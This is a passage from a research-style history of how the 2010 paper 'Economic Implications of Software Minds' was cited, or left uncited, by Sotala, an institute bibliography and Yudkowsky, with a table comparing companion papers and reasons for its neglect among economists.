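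Even an index might undercount the paper's citations, because the paper exists in two forms and an index could treat them as separate works. MIRI's publication list places it in the conference proceedings. The two citing works refer to a Singularity Institute paper dated 10 August 2010, eight weeks before the conference, and give different web addresses for it.

### Citations from the institute's circle

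Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed the ways a mind running on a computer might outperform a human one. He mentioned "Economic Implications of Software Minds" once, while reviewing earlier work, writing that Hanson and Kaas et al. look "more generally at the economic effects of digital minds that can be copied." He did not mention that the paper builds on Romer's model or that growth in it becomes explosive.

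Two later passages in the article discuss similar ideas without mentioning the paper. In one, Sotala described a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and so design the next generation sooner. This could continue until something delayed them, such as the time it takes to build the machines. He cited Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Chalmers for the idea. In the other, he discussed how copying could drive wages down to the cost of running the hardware, and cited two other works by Hanson.

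Sotala also estimated how many copies a single mind could run on stolen hardware. Criminals already controlled networks of hijacked computers, with as many as 350,000 machines by the estimates he cited. If each machine were a hundred times as powerful as a personal computer of the time, and a mind needed 10 trillion calculations a second, such a network could run about 12,000 copies. In the growth model, the number of minds depends on the capital the whole economy has built. Sotala was asking what one mind could acquire, which may be why he didn't use the model further.

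He had ties to the authors. He was a research associate of the institute, had a paper at the Munich conference and thanked Anna Salamon for her comments on the article. But an outside journal published the article after two anonymous reviewers had commented on it, so the reference reached readers beyond the institute.

The other work is the institute's *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, posted for comment in spring 2012 with a request for missing items. It lists the growth paper among 11 works from 2010. A bibliography entry is weaker evidence of use than a citation in an argument, since a compiler can list a paper without relying on its findings.

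The entry is slightly puzzling, because the compiler generally meant to include only works with an extended analysis of AI risk, and Sandberg's report of the talk describes a model of growth, not risk. The paper may discuss danger more than his report suggests, but it seems more likely that the compiler applied the rule loosely, since Hanson's growth model is also on the list.

Any citation of the growth paper in Anna Salamon's 2012 chapter with Muehlhauser would be a self-citation, so it would not show wider interest in the paper.

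### An omission in 2013

Yudkowsky (2013) did not cite the paper in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, although his opening example, Hanson's formal model of economic speedup, rests on much the same assumption.

Yudkowsky mentioned Hanson's model mainly to set it aside. His subject was the intelligence explosion, which he wrote that nobody had modelled formally. He compared the problem to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows only if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other atom to split. Similarly, if improvements to an AI led to too few further improvements, the process would die out. If they led to just enough, they would sustain faster economic growth, as in Hanson's forecasts. If each led to many more, the AI's intelligence would rise abruptly.

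The 2010 model can't be used to predict which of these would happen, because its software minds become more numerous but not smarter. That is a plausible reason for Yudkowsky to have left it out, though he did not give one. He invited outside researchers to work on his question, and asked that they have experience in mathematical economics and be able to solve differential equations. Kaas and his co-authors had already applied that kind of mathematics to a related problem.

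### How the companion papers fared

The table uses the same three reference lists for a rough comparison with the institute's other papers from 2010. It includes all five Munich papers, Shulman's working paper on superorganisms and, as a benchmark, Hanson's growth model.

| Work | Sotala | *AI risk bibliography (draft)* | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Economic Implications of Software Minds" | yes | yes | no |
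| Fox and Shulman on benevolence | no | yes | no |
| Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár on intelligibility | yes | no | no |
| Shulman and Sandberg on surplus hardware | yes | no | no |
| Sotala's 2010 paper on dangerous AI | no | yes | no |
| Shulman on superorganisms | yes | yes | no |
| Hanson's growth model | yes | yes | yes |

On this measure the growth paper did slightly better than the other Munich papers. Yudkowsky's omission of it also looks less deliberate, because he cited none of the ten items the institute produced in 2010.

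The table doesn't show how differently Sotala used these works. He cited Shulman's working paper at least five times, for particular ideas such as replacing tired emulations with rested copies. He also drew on Shulman and Sandberg's argument about surplus hardware, and used the paper by Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár to frame the question of how hard minds would be to improve. He took no comparable idea from the growth paper.

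Shulman's working paper was not widely known either. The LessWrong post *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* notes that nobody had yet posted or discussed the paper on the site, whose readers were its natural audience. Its author was also "mystified" that another writer had covered many of the same ideas without referring to the paper.

All three lists come from the institute's circle, so they provide very little evidence of how outsiders received the papers. Muehlhauser and Helm, who cited Fox and Shulman, also belonged to that circle.

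### Why so few?

Economists may have neglected the paper because few of them read the proceedings of a philosophy conference, though this is conjecture. Low readership of the proceedings can't explain neglect by people who followed the institute's work, since they could read the paper on its website. Sotala cited three other Munich papers as chapters of the proceedings but cited the growth paper as an institute publication, so a reader could find it without opening the book.

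The lack of a journal version probably reduced its citations as well, since a journal would have brought specialist reviewers and an audience of economists. But a paper could be cited without one. Sotala used Hanson's growth model in 2012, describing it as forthcoming in a journal, and Yudkowsky used it a year later, still citing it as an unpublished manuscript.

Hanson's analysis also came twelve years earlier. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) told an online mailing list that he had "finally" done a formal analysis of what uploads or AIs would mean for growth, wages and population. By 2010, people interested in these questions already knew where to find a model. Hanson's model also covered more of their questions, since Sandberg mentions growth but not wages in his account of the 2010 paper.

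This explanation has better evidence than the others. Yudkowsky needed one example of an economic model and chose Hanson's, and Sotala turned to Hanson when discussing wages. Neither compared Hanson's model with the 2010 one, though, so their choices may reflect familiarity more than a judgment of quality.

The paper also appeared when few economists were working on the subject. Trammell and Korinek write that economists have begun to explore such possibilities in earnest only in recent years. They add that most of the models in Sandberg's survey do not spell out how AI would fit into standard economic theory, which they set out to do. Kaas and his co-authors had tried to do this in 2010 with Romer's model.

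Most economists may not have found the conclusion believable either. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) looked at a survey of experts about economic growth up to 2100. Every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average. Davidson cautioned that few of them specialized in such long forecasts and that the survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI. Still, a paper on explosive growth probably had a small potential audience among economists, though it is conjecture that any particular economist saw the paper and dismissed it.

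### Similar models are not evidence of influence

Several later models resemble the 2010 one, but this is weak evidence that the paper had more influence than its citations show, because anyone who starts from standard growth theory and asks what AI would change is likely to end up with something similar. Davidson took models that economists had built to explain ordinary growth, added the assumption that capital can replace labour very effectively, and found that they typically predict explosive growth. By Sandberg's account, Kaas and his co-authors had done the same with one such model.

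One of Trammell and Korinek's models is a closer match. In it, investors can put capital into ordinary equipment or into robots that do a worker's job. While capital is scarce, equipment is the better investment. As capital accumulates, each new piece of equipment adds less to output and workers become more expensive, until robots are worth building. If the exponent on equipment is 1/3 and replacing one worker takes 100 units of capital, robots become worthwhile once the economy has 50 units of capital per worker. Beyond that point, investors can add robots along with equipment, so capital no longer runs into diminishing returns.

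The 2010 model also has a threshold beyond which capital supplies the skill, although there the threshold depends on the level of technology. Despite this similarity, Trammell and Korinek say that a 2001 paper by Hanson and a 2023 paper by Sasaki inspired their model. They also draw on Romer's 1990 model when they discuss wages. Later economists could have reached a similar result from standard theory and other earlier work, without the 2010 paper.

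The paper could have influenced Davidson through personal connections. He thanked Carl Shulman for reviewing drafts and Luke Muehlhauser for comments, and both had worked at the Singularity Institute. He also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who had once doubted the relevance of the institute's publications, for prompting the investigation. Shulman could have told Davidson about his former colleagues' growth model, but Davidson credited him only with reviewing drafts.

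The same acknowledgements name Trammell and Korinek as reviewers, so their own literature review and Davidson's report are not fully independent discoveries of the same result, even if neither draws on the 2010 paper. Showing that the paper influenced either one would require a statement from Davidson, Trammell or Korinek, or the presence in their work of some unusual feature of the 2010 model that they were unlikely to have derived from standard theory.
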